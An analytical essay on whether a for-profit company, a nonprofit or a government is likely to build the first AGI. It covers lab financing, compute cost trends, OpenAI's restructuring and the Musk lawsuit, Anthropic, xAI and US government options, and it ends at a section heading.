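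These totals overstate spending on frontier models. Some of the money pays for warehouses and ordinary cloud computing, and Epoch AI thinks most AI computing power probably doesn't go to the top laboratories. Those laboratories could therefore increase their computing power faster than the industry for a while by taking a larger share of existing chips.

Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 is the clearest example of how much money a for-profit company can raise. NPR's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81.3 billion on strong AI demand* (2026) reports that about $79.4 billion went to the company and the rest to existing stockholders who sold some of their shares. Harvard, the richest university in the world, has an endowment of about $57 billion, which took centuries to build and which donors have largely restricted to particular purposes.

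Even so, the money won't last long. *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company has committed to spend $900 billion on computing power and infrastructure over the coming years, including $70 billion in the next 12 months. The largest share sale in history would cover about 14 months of spending at that rate, or roughly 9% of the total.

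The three largest such sales ever all took place in 2026, and all were by companies involved in AI, according to figures in ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Anthropic's was the largest, followed by the $75 billion sale by SpaceX, which owns xAI, and the $26.5 billion sale by SK Hynix, which makes memory chips for AI.

### Laboratories without shareholders

Several nonprofit, academic and government laboratories train language models, but none has a budget close to those of the leading companies.

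| Laboratory | Known resources | Example of its models | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen Institute for AI (nonprofit) | $152 million award for one five-year project, plus other donations | Olmo 3.1 Think, 32 billion parameters | Fully open models for researchers |
| EleutherAI (nonprofit) | Grants and donated computing power | GPT-NeoX, 20 billion parameters (2022) | Open research on how models work |
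| LawZero (nonprofit) | About $30 million at its launch in 2025 | None at frontier scale | A safer kind of AI that can check other systems |
| ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss supercomputing centre (public) | The Swiss national supercomputer, Alps | Apertus, 70 billion parameters (2025) | An open model in many languages |
| US national laboratories (government) | Supercomputers such as El Capitan, about $600 million | Science models such as AuroraGPT | Weapons simulation and science |

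Ai2, which Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen started in 2014, is probably the strongest of the nonprofits. The award in the table, announced in August 2025, combines $75 million from the US National Science Foundation and $77 million from Nvidia, a total that Anthropic now spends on computing in about a day and a half.

Ai2 gets strong results for the money it spends. According to Stanford HAI, its Olmo 3.1 Think matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks, though Grok 4 has nearly 90 times as many parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Ai2's researchers achieved this largely by carefully choosing and cleaning their training data. But Olmo came out about five months after Grok 4, and matching a model on several tests is easier than matching it on everything people use it for.

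EleutherAI began in 2020 as a group of volunteers on a chat server who wanted to reproduce OpenAI's GPT-3. The cloud company CoreWeave donated the computers for GPT-NeoX, which was one of the largest openly available language models when it came out but had about a ninth as many parameters as GPT-3. EleutherAI has since concentrated on interpretability, datasets and tests, where a small budget can achieve more.

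Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who founded LawZero, wants to build a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own, partly so that it can act as a check on AI agents. He isn't trying to build AGI first. If LawZero succeeded, its system might not count as the first AGI under a definition such as OpenAI's, which requires a high degree of autonomy.

The national laboratories have far more money than any of these nonprofits, but they spend most of it on other things. The El Capitan supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is used mainly to simulate nuclear weapons, and it cost less than a tenth as much as xAI's Colossus. When Los Alamos wanted a strong reasoning model in 2025, it installed one of OpenAI's on its own supercomputer.

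### Why the money goes to companies

The legal scholar Henry Hansmann gave the standard economic account of nonprofits in *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980). He argued that they tend to arise where buyers cannot tell whether they got what they paid for, a problem he called "contract failure". Someone who gives money for famine relief, for example, never sees the food arrive. A for-profit supplier could deliver less than it promised and pay the difference to its owners. A nonprofit's managers can't pay themselves the surplus, so donors have more reason to trust them.

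Contract failure, where customers can't judge the quality of what they buy, doesn't apply to most of what AI companies sell. A firm that pays for a coding model can see whether the code works and switch suppliers if it doesn't. Safety is a much better fit, because a customer can't easily check how carefully a laboratory tested a model or how the model will behave in unusual conditions. This may explain why people want a nonprofit to oversee AGI, but it doesn't give the nonprofit a way to pay for AGI. Much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people who never bought it, so customers have little reason to pay extra for a supplier they can trust.

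Hansmann also saw that the ban on distributing profits makes it hard for nonprofits to raise capital. An investor will fund a project that will probably fail if success would pay back many times the investment. A nonprofit can't offer that return. It can borrow, but a lender gets only the agreed interest however well the project goes, and so wants collateral and a borrower with reliable income.

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that investors committed $34.5 billion to a separate company that buys Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which helps make the chips, promised to cover most of the lenders' losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stopped paying. The largest part of this guaranteed debt pays 5.75% interest, while the $4.5 billion without a guarantee pays 8.5%. Not all of that difference is due to the guarantee,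 because the guaranteed lenders are also repaid first.

In principle, a nonprofit could sign the same kind of lease. Broadcom would still want to sell chips, and lenders would still have the chips as collateral. A nonprofit can also have a large income. Kaiser Permanente, an American nonprofit health group, takes in more than $100 billion a year. But it took decades to reach that size, and a laboratory has to spend billions on models before it has anything to sell. Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $47 billion by May 2026, up from about $9 billion five months earlier, and it funded that growth by selling stock to investors, which a nonprofit can't do. OpenAI started as a nonprofit and restructured to raise capital.

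Stock also helps a company hire. A young company can offer researchers shares that may become extremely valuable, while spending little cash at the time. The offer appeals most to people who think AGI is close, who are often the people a laboratory wants. As Ortutay notes, Anthropic's listing lets employees begin selling their vested stock, and many will become millionaires. A nonprofit may pay high salaries, but it has no shares to give. The main US federal pay scale stops just below $200,000, although the contractors that run most national laboratories can pay more.

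The leading companies can also afford high salaries. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated revenue per employee at about $14 million for Anthropic and $6.5 million for OpenAI. Some researchers will accept much lower pay to work on something they believe in, but a frontier laboratory needs hundreds of them, along with engineers who may not share the mission.

### Could a government outspend them?

Governments can tax and borrow, so they don't need shareholders. The US federal government spends about $7 trillion a year. At the height of the Apollo programme in the 1960s, NASA received about 4.4% of federal spending, and the same share today would be about $310 billion. That is six times OpenAI's computing budget for 2026, but less than half of what Meta, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon together plan to spend.

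In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) expected the cost of the strongest models to rise until only the richest companies and states could pay it. He calculated that a training run in 2030 could use 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4's, with cumulative investment in the hundreds of billions of dollars. He thought no academic group, open-source group or start-up could raise that much. Anthropic, then three years old, may now be an exception, though it relied heavily on the "compute partnerships" with large technology companies that Belfield also mentions.

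The economic case for public funding is that markets underprovide things, such as basic science, whose benefits go mostly to people who don't pay for them. In AI, safety research and protection against theft by foreign spies are good candidates, since a company that prevents a disaster can't charge everyone who benefits. A government could also value AGI for defence in a way that no customer would.

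This is a good argument for spending public money on AI, but a weaker one for building a rival laboratory. Companies already seem to do enough work on making AI more capable, and if anything are racing to do more than their own employees think wise. A government that wants safer or more secure AI can fund research, pay for better security or buy what the companies make, all of which cost less than matching the strongest models. It has a stronger reason to run the project itself if it thinks that no private owner should control the result. Belfield makes roughly that case for a public-private partnership involving the US and its allies, which he argues would be more legitimate and secure than a project led by large technology companies. But companies could still do much of the work in such a partnership.

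Europe's current plans also rely on private money. The EU intends to help pay for five "AI gigafactories", each with the computing power of at least 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. According to interface, a European technology think tank, a €20 billion public fund would cover about a third of the capital costs. The five gigafactories together would have at least 500,000 H100-equivalents, or about 3% of Stanford HAI's world total of 17.1 million.

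Money alone wouldn't quickly give a government the strongest models. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the leading AI chips, and cloud companies have ordered large numbers of them. Epoch AI reports an estimate that demand for AI output is growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to supply it grows three- or fourfold. A government entering this market late would have to outbid the companies, wait its turn or use its legal powers.

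### Will falling costs let small groups catch up?

The main objection is that AI is getting cheaper extremely fast. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises an Epoch AI study that tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks over about three years. The benchmarks covered mathematics, science and games such as chess. The cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, an exam in PhD-level science, cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer model did it for 0.04 cents a question.

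Prices are clearly falling, but other estimates of how fast vary a lot. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study that found prices fell between 10-fold and 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance, and another that found a 24.5-fold fall on one mathematics benchmark but only 3.2-fold on a harder one.

These figures measure the cost of running a model, but a group that wants to build AGI also has to train one. Prices may also have fallen partly because investors cover part of the cost of each answer. Nils Lehr, a reader of the Epoch article, suggested that the price curve would be flatter if it included AI companies' losses. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a given level of performance falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year after two years.

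The bigger problem for small groups is that the leaders benefit from falling costs too. Suppose, for illustration, that training a model of a given ability becomes four times cheaper each year, and that the leader also spends 2.4 times as much each year, as in the trend that Cottier and colleagues found. What the leader can train then grows by 4 × 2.4, or 9.6 times, a year. Over two years that is about 92 times. A group with a hundredth of the leader's budget could therefore train roughly what the leader could have trained two years earlier. In general:

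Lag in years = log(leader's budget ÷ small group's budget) ÷ log(9.6)

If the small group's budget stays the same for another year, the leader will be spending 240 times as much and the lag will have grown to about 2.4 years. Using Epoch's 13-fold fall instead of the fourfold one, which is generous to the small group, cuts today's lag from two years to about 16 months, but the lag still grows. A group's budget has to grow as fast as the leader's to keep the lag constant, and faster to catch up. Tabarrok (2026) argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that open models are less of a threat to the leading companies than they look, because the newest models are both smarter and cheaper to run at any given level of performance.

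Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are much less than two years behind closed ones. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by about four months on its capabilities index, a gap that had widened slightly since October 2025. The simple calculation doesn't account for open-weight developers learning from published research and training on the outputs of stronger models. Epoch's comparison covers only released models, so the lag behind the companies' internal models is longer.

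A four-month gap would be small enough for a lucky breakthrough to change who leads. But most of the strongest open-weight models come from companies, such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot in China. If one of them got to AGI first, the question would probably still resolve "yes", depending on how a judge views Chinese companies' ties to the state. A true "open-source collaboration" would need volunteers or nonprofits to do the work, and they have the smallest budgets.

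Falling costs will probably let universities and nonprofits build an AGI eventually, but they would be first only if something stopped the leaders or if money turned out not to matter much. Belfield acknowledges that his conclusions would be much weaker if scaling stopped working, or if better algorithms, or training spread across many locations, reduced the need for giant data centres. If building an AGI depends on a new idea, a professor might have it, but would then have to test it before a company with thousands of times more computing power heard about it or hired the professor.

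### If the money runs out

Companies' advantage depends on investors continuing to fund them. In August 2026, Epoch AI concluded from Anthropic's case that financing was unlikely to limit computing growth in the near term. The deals it studied had raised nearly $50 billion in debt for a programme that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion.

Investors were more nervous by November. Ortutay describes market uncertainty after the ouster of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and worries about an AI bubble. Lenders feared that AI companies had taken on too much debt without a clear path to profit. Borrowing had also become more expensive, partly because of inflation fears and partly because the industry needed so much cash. Under the guarantees that Epoch AI describes, Broadcom would have to cover some of the losses if Anthropic stopped paying for its chips,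 so trouble at one company could spread to another.

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, above the $70 to $78 it had originally expected. The price closed at $97.17 on the first day of trading, just over 17% above the offer price, according to ABC News. So investors still had plenty of money for a leading laboratory, although Ortutay reports that several other technology companies withdrew their planned share sales.

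A serious crash would hurt the independent laboratories first. Anthropic and OpenAI have both lost money overall, and they have promised to buy far more computing power than they can currently pay for. Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta have large profits from other businesses, but they aren't immune. According to Epoch AI, the five biggest cloud companies were on course for their capital spending to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta can still cut back and survive, while a laboratory that can't pay for its computing power may not.

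Under Anthropic's financing contracts, if it defaulted on its chip leases, Broadcom could take over the lease or arrange a sale of the chips. Google has given similar guarantees for the data centres that house the chips, and at one site it could take over the lease itself. Google would then have extra data centres just as one of its main rivals had failed and many of that rival's researchers were looking for jobs. The lead would pass from one for-profit company to another. Similarly, after the panic of 1893, American railways with about a quarter of the country's track went bankrupt, but bankers such as J. P. Morgan reorganised them and they remained private companies.

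The state could also nationalise laboratories that fail, as some people have proposed. Buying one would cost less after a crash than before, but a government dealing with a financial crisis would have many other demands on its money, and voters who had just watched AI investments collapse might not want to own a laboratory.

A third possibility is that nobody takes over the lead for a while. If spending stopped growing, the companies would still have their existing data centres and could still improve their algorithms, but AGI might take years longer. The delay would give governments more time to organise their own projects, and it would help universities by allowing costs to fall further. It probably wouldn't help nonprofits much in the short run, since much of their potential funding comes from the AI boom. For example, Nvidia funds Ai2, and the OpenAI Foundation's wealth is mostly OpenAI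 stock.

For a rough idea of the effect, suppose there is a one-in-four chance of a crash bad enough to stall the leading laboratories before AGI. Suppose also that the chance of a for-profit developer is 87% without a crash, as on Metaculus, and 75% with one:

(0.75 × 87%) + (0.25 × 75%) = 84%

A crash would have to be both likely and unusually favourable to governments to lower the forecast by much more than three points.

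## Laboratories that tried to avoid the ordinary company form

Four of the five leading laboratories started with some protection against becoming an ordinary business. DeepMind negotiated safeguards when it sold itself to Google, OpenAI was a nonprofit, and Anthropic and xAI were public benefit corporations. Meta never tried anything similar. The other four all came under pressure to raise more money, and their protections lasted better at some than at others.

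### DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 as a private company to build AGI. It had almost nothing to sell. Its early investors included Elon Musk, Peter Thiel's venture fund and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. In return, the founders asked Google to keep their technology out of military use and to set up an ethics board. In 2019, The Economist's magazine *1843* reported that a confidential agreement also gave the ethics board control of any AGI that DeepMind built.

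Google never named the members of DeepMind's ethics board, which reportedly met only once. DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating for more independence. According to The Wall Street Journal, they suggested, among other ideas, a legal structure used by nonprofits, because they thought no single company should control the powerful AI they were working on. Google ended the talks in 2021.

DeepMind had little bargaining power. It lost about £477 million in 2019, and its parent wrote off about £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt that year. Google had no obvious reason to keep paying for a laboratory it didn't control, and few investors could have replaced Google. In April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Alphabet merged DeepMind with its other main AI group, Google Brain. The combined laboratory builds Google's commercial models.

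DeepMind had always been a company, so the sale changed its owner but not its form. The main weakness of its safeguards was that, as far as anyone knows, nobody outside Google could enforce them.

### OpenAI's nonprofit years

OpenAI's founders started it partly in response to Google's purchase of DeepMind, because they didn't want one company to control AGI. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) described itself as a nonprofit "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It would encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. The founders hoped this would attract the best people in the field, and it seems to have worked. *Can Generative AI be Egalitarian?* (Feldman, Foulds and Pan, 2025) credits the nonprofit mission with helping OpenAI recruit leading researchers such as Ilya Sutskever, who became its research director.

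Donors committed $1 billion to OpenAI, which expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of it in the next few years. OpenAI (2024) reported receiving $137 million in cash donations, about 14% of the commitment. Microsoft's and Google's cloud services each gave it at least $50 million in computing credits and discounts, and Amazon gave $1.8 million. The shortfall hardly mattered at first, because the founders thought progress depended more on good ideas than on supercomputers.

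They changed their minds as the strongest systems used more and more computing power. By 2019 they estimated that building AGI would take about $10 billion, more than 70 times what donors had given in cash. That March, OpenAI (2019) announced the capped-profit company, saying that no existing legal structure struck the right balance between raising capital and serving the mission. Most of the staff, about 100 people, now worked for the company.

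The new company had other protections besides the cap. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors and employees signed agreements with a prominent warning on the first page that the company's duty to its charter came before their returns. The nonprofit's board kept control of the company and used that power when it briefly dismissed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in November 2023.

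OpenAI adopted the capped-profit form to gain access to investors, and it expected its daily work to stay the same. It planned to concentrate on research rather than commercial products, and to work out how to earn a return only after it had created safe AGI. That plan lasted about a year. The company raised over $100 million and then $1 billion from Microsoft, but by 2020 it had to show that its technology could earn revenue before it could raise more, so it built its first product.

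OpenAI wrote its account of these years in December 2024, while trying to justify another restructuring, so it had a reason to stress how much money it needed. The account is still believable, because Anthropic now spends about $10 billion on computing in a single quarter, as much as OpenAI once thought the whole project would cost.

### The plan to end nonprofit control

In autumn 2024, investors invested in OpenAI at a valuation of $157 billion. Feldman and colleagues cite a New York Times report that the investment would turn into debt if OpenAI did not restructure as a for-profit business within two years. Debt, unlike equity, has to be repaid, so this term gave OpenAI's leaders a strong reason to change the structure.

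OpenAI published its plan that December. The company would become a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares, and would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would own some of the shares and hire its own staff to do charitable work in health care, education and science. OpenAI argued that investors would supply the capital it needed only if they got "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness".

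Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's work on AI policy, saw "red flags" in the plan, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024). OpenAI hadn't explained how many votes each party would have, and he worried that a rich nonprofit alongside the company would give it an excuse to behave like any other. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) notes that the nonprofit would have had no more power over the company than any minority shareholder.

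Musk made the plan more expensive. In February 2025 he led a group of investors that offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets. OpenAI's board refused, and in a countersuit two months later OpenAI (2025) called the offer a "sham bid" meant to harm a competitor. The offer was still awkward for OpenAI because the company had promised the nonprofit a fair price for what it was giving up, and news reports had put the stake under discussion at about $30 billion.

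The attorneys general of Delaware and California had more power than Musk because they supervise charities in their states and could have gone to court to block the plan. On 5 May 2025 OpenAI dropped the part that would have ended the nonprofit's control (O'Brien and Beaty, 2025, *OpenAI's CEO just ditched a months-long effort to abandon non-profit control*). OpenAI (2025) said it made the decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking to both attorneys general.

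OpenAI still decided to remove its profit cap. Altman told employees that the cap had made sense when one AGI project seemed likely to dominate, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". He also wrote that OpenAI needed hundreds of billions of dollars and might eventually need trillions.

Investors accepted the compromise. SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, reaffirmed its commitment of up to $30 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures as public benefit corporation under non-profit control* (2025). In December, OpenAI had presented ordinary shares and the end of nonprofit control as a single package. Investors' willingness to take ordinary shares while the nonprofit kept control suggests that they objected mainly to the limit on their returns.

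The restructuring closed on 28 October 2025. This table, adapted from Not For Private Gain's comparison, shows how much the outcome differed from both the old structure and the original plan.

| | 2019–2025 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Does the nonprofit control the company? | Yes, including its management | No | Partly: it appoints the directors and can stop a model's release |
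| Does the nonprofit govern AGI once it exists? | Yes | No | No |
| Does the promise to stop competing with a safer project apply? | Yes | Not by default | Yes |
| Nonprofit's financial share | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | About 9–19%, from news reports | 26%, plus a warrant |

The row about governing AGI matters most for the forecasting question. OpenAI had promised that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern", and Microsoft's licence did not cover them. If OpenAI had built AGI in 2024, a nonprofit would have decided whether to sell it. Not For Private Gain calls the end of this arrangement "a poignant loss", though it admits that the promise would have been hard to combine with a public share sale. Judged by ultimate control, OpenAI had a considerably stronger claim to be a nonprofit project before October 2025 than it has now.

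The nonprofit also has more to gain from the company's growth. Taylor (2025) points out in *Built to benefit everyone* that the nonprofit's stake will be worth more the better OpenAI's business does, and that this money will fund its charitable work, starting with a $25 billion commitment. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant's tenfold target could make the nonprofit favour speed when caution would better serve the public.

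In late 2024, Feldman and colleagues called OpenAI's full transition to a for-profit company "a near certainty". They were right about the profit cap but too pessimistic about the nonprofit's control, which might have ended if the two attorneys general had not intervened.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and Greg Brockman in a California state court, then withdrew the case and filed a new one in federal court on 5 August. He later added Microsoft as a defendant. Two main claims reached trial in April 2026. The first was breach of charitable trust. Such a trust can arise when somebody gives money for a particular charitable purpose, which the recipient must then respect. The second was unjust enrichment, the claim that the defendants had made gains they could not fairly keep. The trial also covered a claim that Microsoft had helped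 OpenAI commit the breach.

Musk wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman, dismantle the for-profit structure and make OpenAI and Microsoft pay the nonprofit up to $134 billion, or $150 billion by some accounts. Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) puts his donations at $38 million, while The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* puts them at about $44 million. Both figures are consistent with OpenAI's statement that he gave less than a third of its $137 million.

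The founding documents supported Musk's case. The 2015 announcement promised to build value for everyone rather than shareholders, and OpenAI's incorporation papers state that it does not exist for anyone's private gain. His lawyers argued that after 2019 Altman and Brockman had treated the nonprofit as a "shell", moving its staff and intellectual property into the company. The 2019 announcement confirms that the staff moved.

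The Next Web calls a private journal entry by Brockman the most damaging evidence against OpenAI. In November 2017 he wrote, in effect, that the founders could not credibly say they were committed to a nonprofit if they planned to turn it into a benefit corporation a few months later. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers cited the entry in January 2026 when she allowed the case to go to trial.

OpenAI replied that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever and that Musk's donations came without conditions. By 2017 the founders, including Musk, believed they needed a for-profit arm to raise money and attract researchers. Musk wanted to control it and also suggested merging OpenAI into his car company, Tesla, but the others refused. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports Altman's testimony that they had started OpenAI partly because they "didn't think AGI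 could be under the control of any one person". Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director who has four children with Musk, did not support his account of what the founders had promised.

Much of this evidence is consistent. The founders probably meant what they wrote in 2015 and concluded within two years that a nonprofit couldn't pay for the work. By then, their main disagreement was about who would run the company. People who now accuse each other of lying agree that they all wanted a for-profit arm in 2017, which is stronger evidence about the pressure on nonprofits than anything OpenAI has published.

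On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for about two hours, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. They never ruled on the founders' intentions because both sides had agreed to a verdict form that put the time limits first (The Ringer, 2026). The verdict was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it the same day and dismissed the claims.

The time limits depended on the claim. In an earlier motion, OpenAI (2025) had argued for a two-year limit on one version of unjust enrichment and a three-year limit on another. The American Bazaar reports that the jury treated a claim as too late if Musk's losses came before 5 August 2021 for the charitable trust, 5 August 2022 for unjust enrichment, or 14 November 2021 for Microsoft's part. Musk testified that he had understood the full picture only in 2022, when Microsoft was preparing to invest $10 billion. But OpenAI had announced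 both the for-profit company and Microsoft's first $1 billion in 2019, so the jury's conclusion isn't surprising.

The verdict leaves open whether OpenAI's founders created a charitable trust and broke it, and whether a donor can sue to enforce such a trust. As The Next Web notes, the usual view is that enforcement is up to state officials, and California's attorney general had declined to join Musk's case. The founders of a future nonprofit laboratory therefore still don't know whether their early donors could stop it from becoming a company.

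Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states (The Decoder, *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"*, 2026). His chances look poor. The judge expected an appeal to be difficult because the jury had decided a question of fact, which appeals courts seldom reopen (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). Civil appeals there often take more than a year, and even a win might only lead to another trial.

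A victory for Musk might not have made a nonprofit AGI much more likely. An order to dismantle OpenAI's for-profit structure would have cut it off from investors while Google and Anthropic continued as before. That would probably have removed OpenAI from the race, and OpenAI was the only leading laboratory that a judge might plausibly classify as a nonprofit.

### Anthropic

Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI and had seen a nonprofit struggle to raise capital. They started their own laboratory in 2021 as a public benefit corporation.

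Anthropic's first large investors were people who shared its worries about AI. Jaan Tallinn led a $124 million round in 2021, and Sam Bankman-Fried, then head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led a $580 million round in 2022. FTX went bankrupt that November. Anthropic says it trained the first version of its Claude model in spring 2022 and kept it for safety research. It released Claude in March 2023, after ChatGPT had shown how large the market was. Later that year, Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion and Google up to $2 billion.

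As it raised larger sums, Anthropic became less selective about its investors. In a July 2025 message to staff, which Wired published, Dario Amodei said the company would seek money from the Gulf states. He had reservations about enriching authoritarian governments, but wrote that it was hard to run a business on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from its success. Anthropic listed its shares on the stock market in November 2026, after which anybody could buy them.

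Anthropic has kept its public benefit status, and it introduced the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, as the large technology companies were investing. Anthropic is the best evidence that a laboratory can fund frontier models while an independent body picks most of its directors. It never tried to cap its investors' returns, so it avoided the part of OpenAI's structure that investors liked least.

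### xAI

Musk incorporated xAI as a Nevada benefit corporation in March 2023, but the company had dropped that status by May 2024, when it announced a $6 billion funding round. Musk was then suing OpenAI for abandoning its public purpose. xAI didn't announce the change, and few people noticed. Feldman and colleagues still listed xAI as a public benefit corporation in February 2025, and so did Altman in his letter to OpenAI's employees that May.

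In March 2025 xAI merged with X, Musk's social media company, and in February 2026 SpaceX absorbed both. SpaceX sold shares to the public later that year. By September, AppleInsider's *OpenAI won't get to see terms of settlement between Apple and SpaceXAI* (2026) referred to the formerly separate laboratory as SpaceXAI.

No attorney general, trust or nonprofit parent had the power to object when xAI gave up its benefit corporation status and the public purpose that came with it. The effect of the change is hard to judge, because a benefit corporation's directors have so much discretion that xAI might have behaved the same way if it had kept the status.

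### How much four cases can prove

It is tempting to conclude that AI laboratories always turn into ordinary companies. But only OpenAI has actually gone from nonprofit to company, since the other three were for-profit from the start. Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to make a forecast from a few cases. If something happened in s out of n past cases, the rule puts the chance of its happening in the next one at:

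(s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

With one conversion in one case, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 2 ÷ 3, or 67%, chance that the next frontier nonprofit would also become a company. Counting all four laboratories as conversions would raise the figure to 83%, but three of them were not conversions. The cost of frontier models is a better reason than these histories to expect a high figure.

The laboratories also influenced one another. Musk invested in DeepMind, co-founded OpenAI and started xAI. Tallinn backed both DeepMind and Anthropic. Google bought DeepMind, gave OpenAI computing credits and invested in Anthropic. OpenAI's founders were reacting to DeepMind's sale, and Anthropic's had worked at OpenAI. All four laboratories could therefore have shared a mistaken belief, for example that AGI needs enormous amounts of capital. The success of large models makes that unlikely, but four unconnected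 groups reaching the same conclusion would have been stronger evidence that AGI needs that much capital.

Another problem is that these laboratories are well known because they reached the frontier. Suppose ten nonprofits set out to build AGI, and nine stayed nonprofits and fell behind, while one became a company and caught up with the leaders. Someone who looked only at the frontier would see the one that converted and miss the nine that didn't. So the histories can't show that nonprofit laboratories usually convert. In this example, though, a nonprofit still wouldn't build the first AGI, because those that kept their form fell behind. The Allen Institute for AI and EleutherAI seem to be real examples of laboratories that stayed nonprofits and fell behind.

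No laboratory has yet provided a convincing counterexample by training frontier models for several years, at today's prices, while employing its researchers in an organisation that cannot pay out profits. OpenAI came closest before 2019, when it was among the leaders in language models, but frontier research then cost a tiny fraction of what it does now. The Allen Institute has remained a nonprofit but has not reached the frontier. Safe Superintelligence, which Sutskever founded in 2024 after leaving OpenAI, has tried to avoid commercial pressure by not selling products while it works on its main goal, but it is an ordinary company with investors. Feldman and colleagues suggest developing AI in the way volunteers write Wikipedia, which would be a counterexample if it worked at the frontier.

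Investors do not always end up in control. OpenAI tried to end its nonprofit's control and failed, and Anthropic's trust survived a record share sale. DeepMind's ethics board and xAI's public purpose did not last. The protections that survived had someone outside the company's management with a legal right to defend them, but these are only four cases, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's arrangements are still new.

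The AI boom itself may have created enough charitable wealth to pay for a counterexample. At the offer price, the shares that Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away are worth about $112 billion:

7 founders × 240 million shares × $83 × 80% ≈ $112 billion

That would cover slightly more than twice OpenAI's computing budget for 2026. The OpenAI Foundation has even more on paper. But both fortunes consist mostly of shares in AI companies, so either donor would have to sell those shares to fund a laboratory that competed with the same companies.

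## How the US government could take over, and what it has done so far

OpenAI stopped being purely a nonprofit because donors couldn't pay for AGI. The US government could pay for it and can also give companies orders. It has six main ways to take charge of an AGI project, and in most of them a for-profit company would still do the work. The last column of the table is based on the legal form of the researchers' employer, because that criterion best fits Metaculus's wording.

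| Route | New law needed? | American precedent | Would the builder count as for-profit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | No, only funding | Pentagon contracts with four AI companies, 2025 | Yes |
| Consortium | Probably not, only funding | Sematech, a group of chip companies, 1987 | Yes if member companies employ the researchers, otherwise unclear |
| Compulsion | No, while the Defense Production Act is in force | Rationing of metals in the Korean War | Yes |
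| Shareholding | Not if the company agrees | Intel, 2025 | Yes |
| Nationalisation | Almost certainly | Conrail, a railway company, 1976 | No if the staff join the government, arguably yes if the company survives |
| Ban on private work, then a public project | Yes | Atomic Energy Act, 1946 | Usually no |

### Contracts and consortia

To sign a contract, the government needs only money from Congress and a willing company. In July 2025 the Department of Defense awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each for help using AI in military work. The companies still decided which models to train. A contract for AGI might give officials much more control, but the researchers would still work for the company.

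Antitrust law restricts how competitors can cooperate in a consortium. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the president can approve a voluntary agreement among companies, which gives those that follow it a defence against antitrust claims. The closest precedent in research is Sematech, which 14 American chip companies formed to catch up with Japan. It was a nonprofit, and the Department of Defense paid about half of its budget, but many of its engineers were on loan from the member companies. If a body like that built AGI, anyone judging whether a for-profit company built it would have to choose between the nonprofit that ran the project and the companies that employed many of the researchers.

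The Energy Department already runs a programme that looks a little like a consortium, the Genesis Mission. President Trump launched it in November 2025 with an order that compared it to the Manhattan Project. Long (2025), in *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump’s science directives*, reports that 24 companies, including Nvidia, Google and OpenAI, sent representatives to the first official meeting.

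Under the Genesis Mission order, the Department of Energy is to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data, and to train models and AI agents that can help run experiments. The comparison with the Manhattan Project is misleading if it suggests a race to AGI. The largest machine the department announced in 2025, Solstice at Argonne National Laboratory, was to have 100,000 Nvidia chips, half as many as xAI's Colossus already had that March. Genesis could still give a future AGI project some computers and a list of partners.

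### The Defense Production Act

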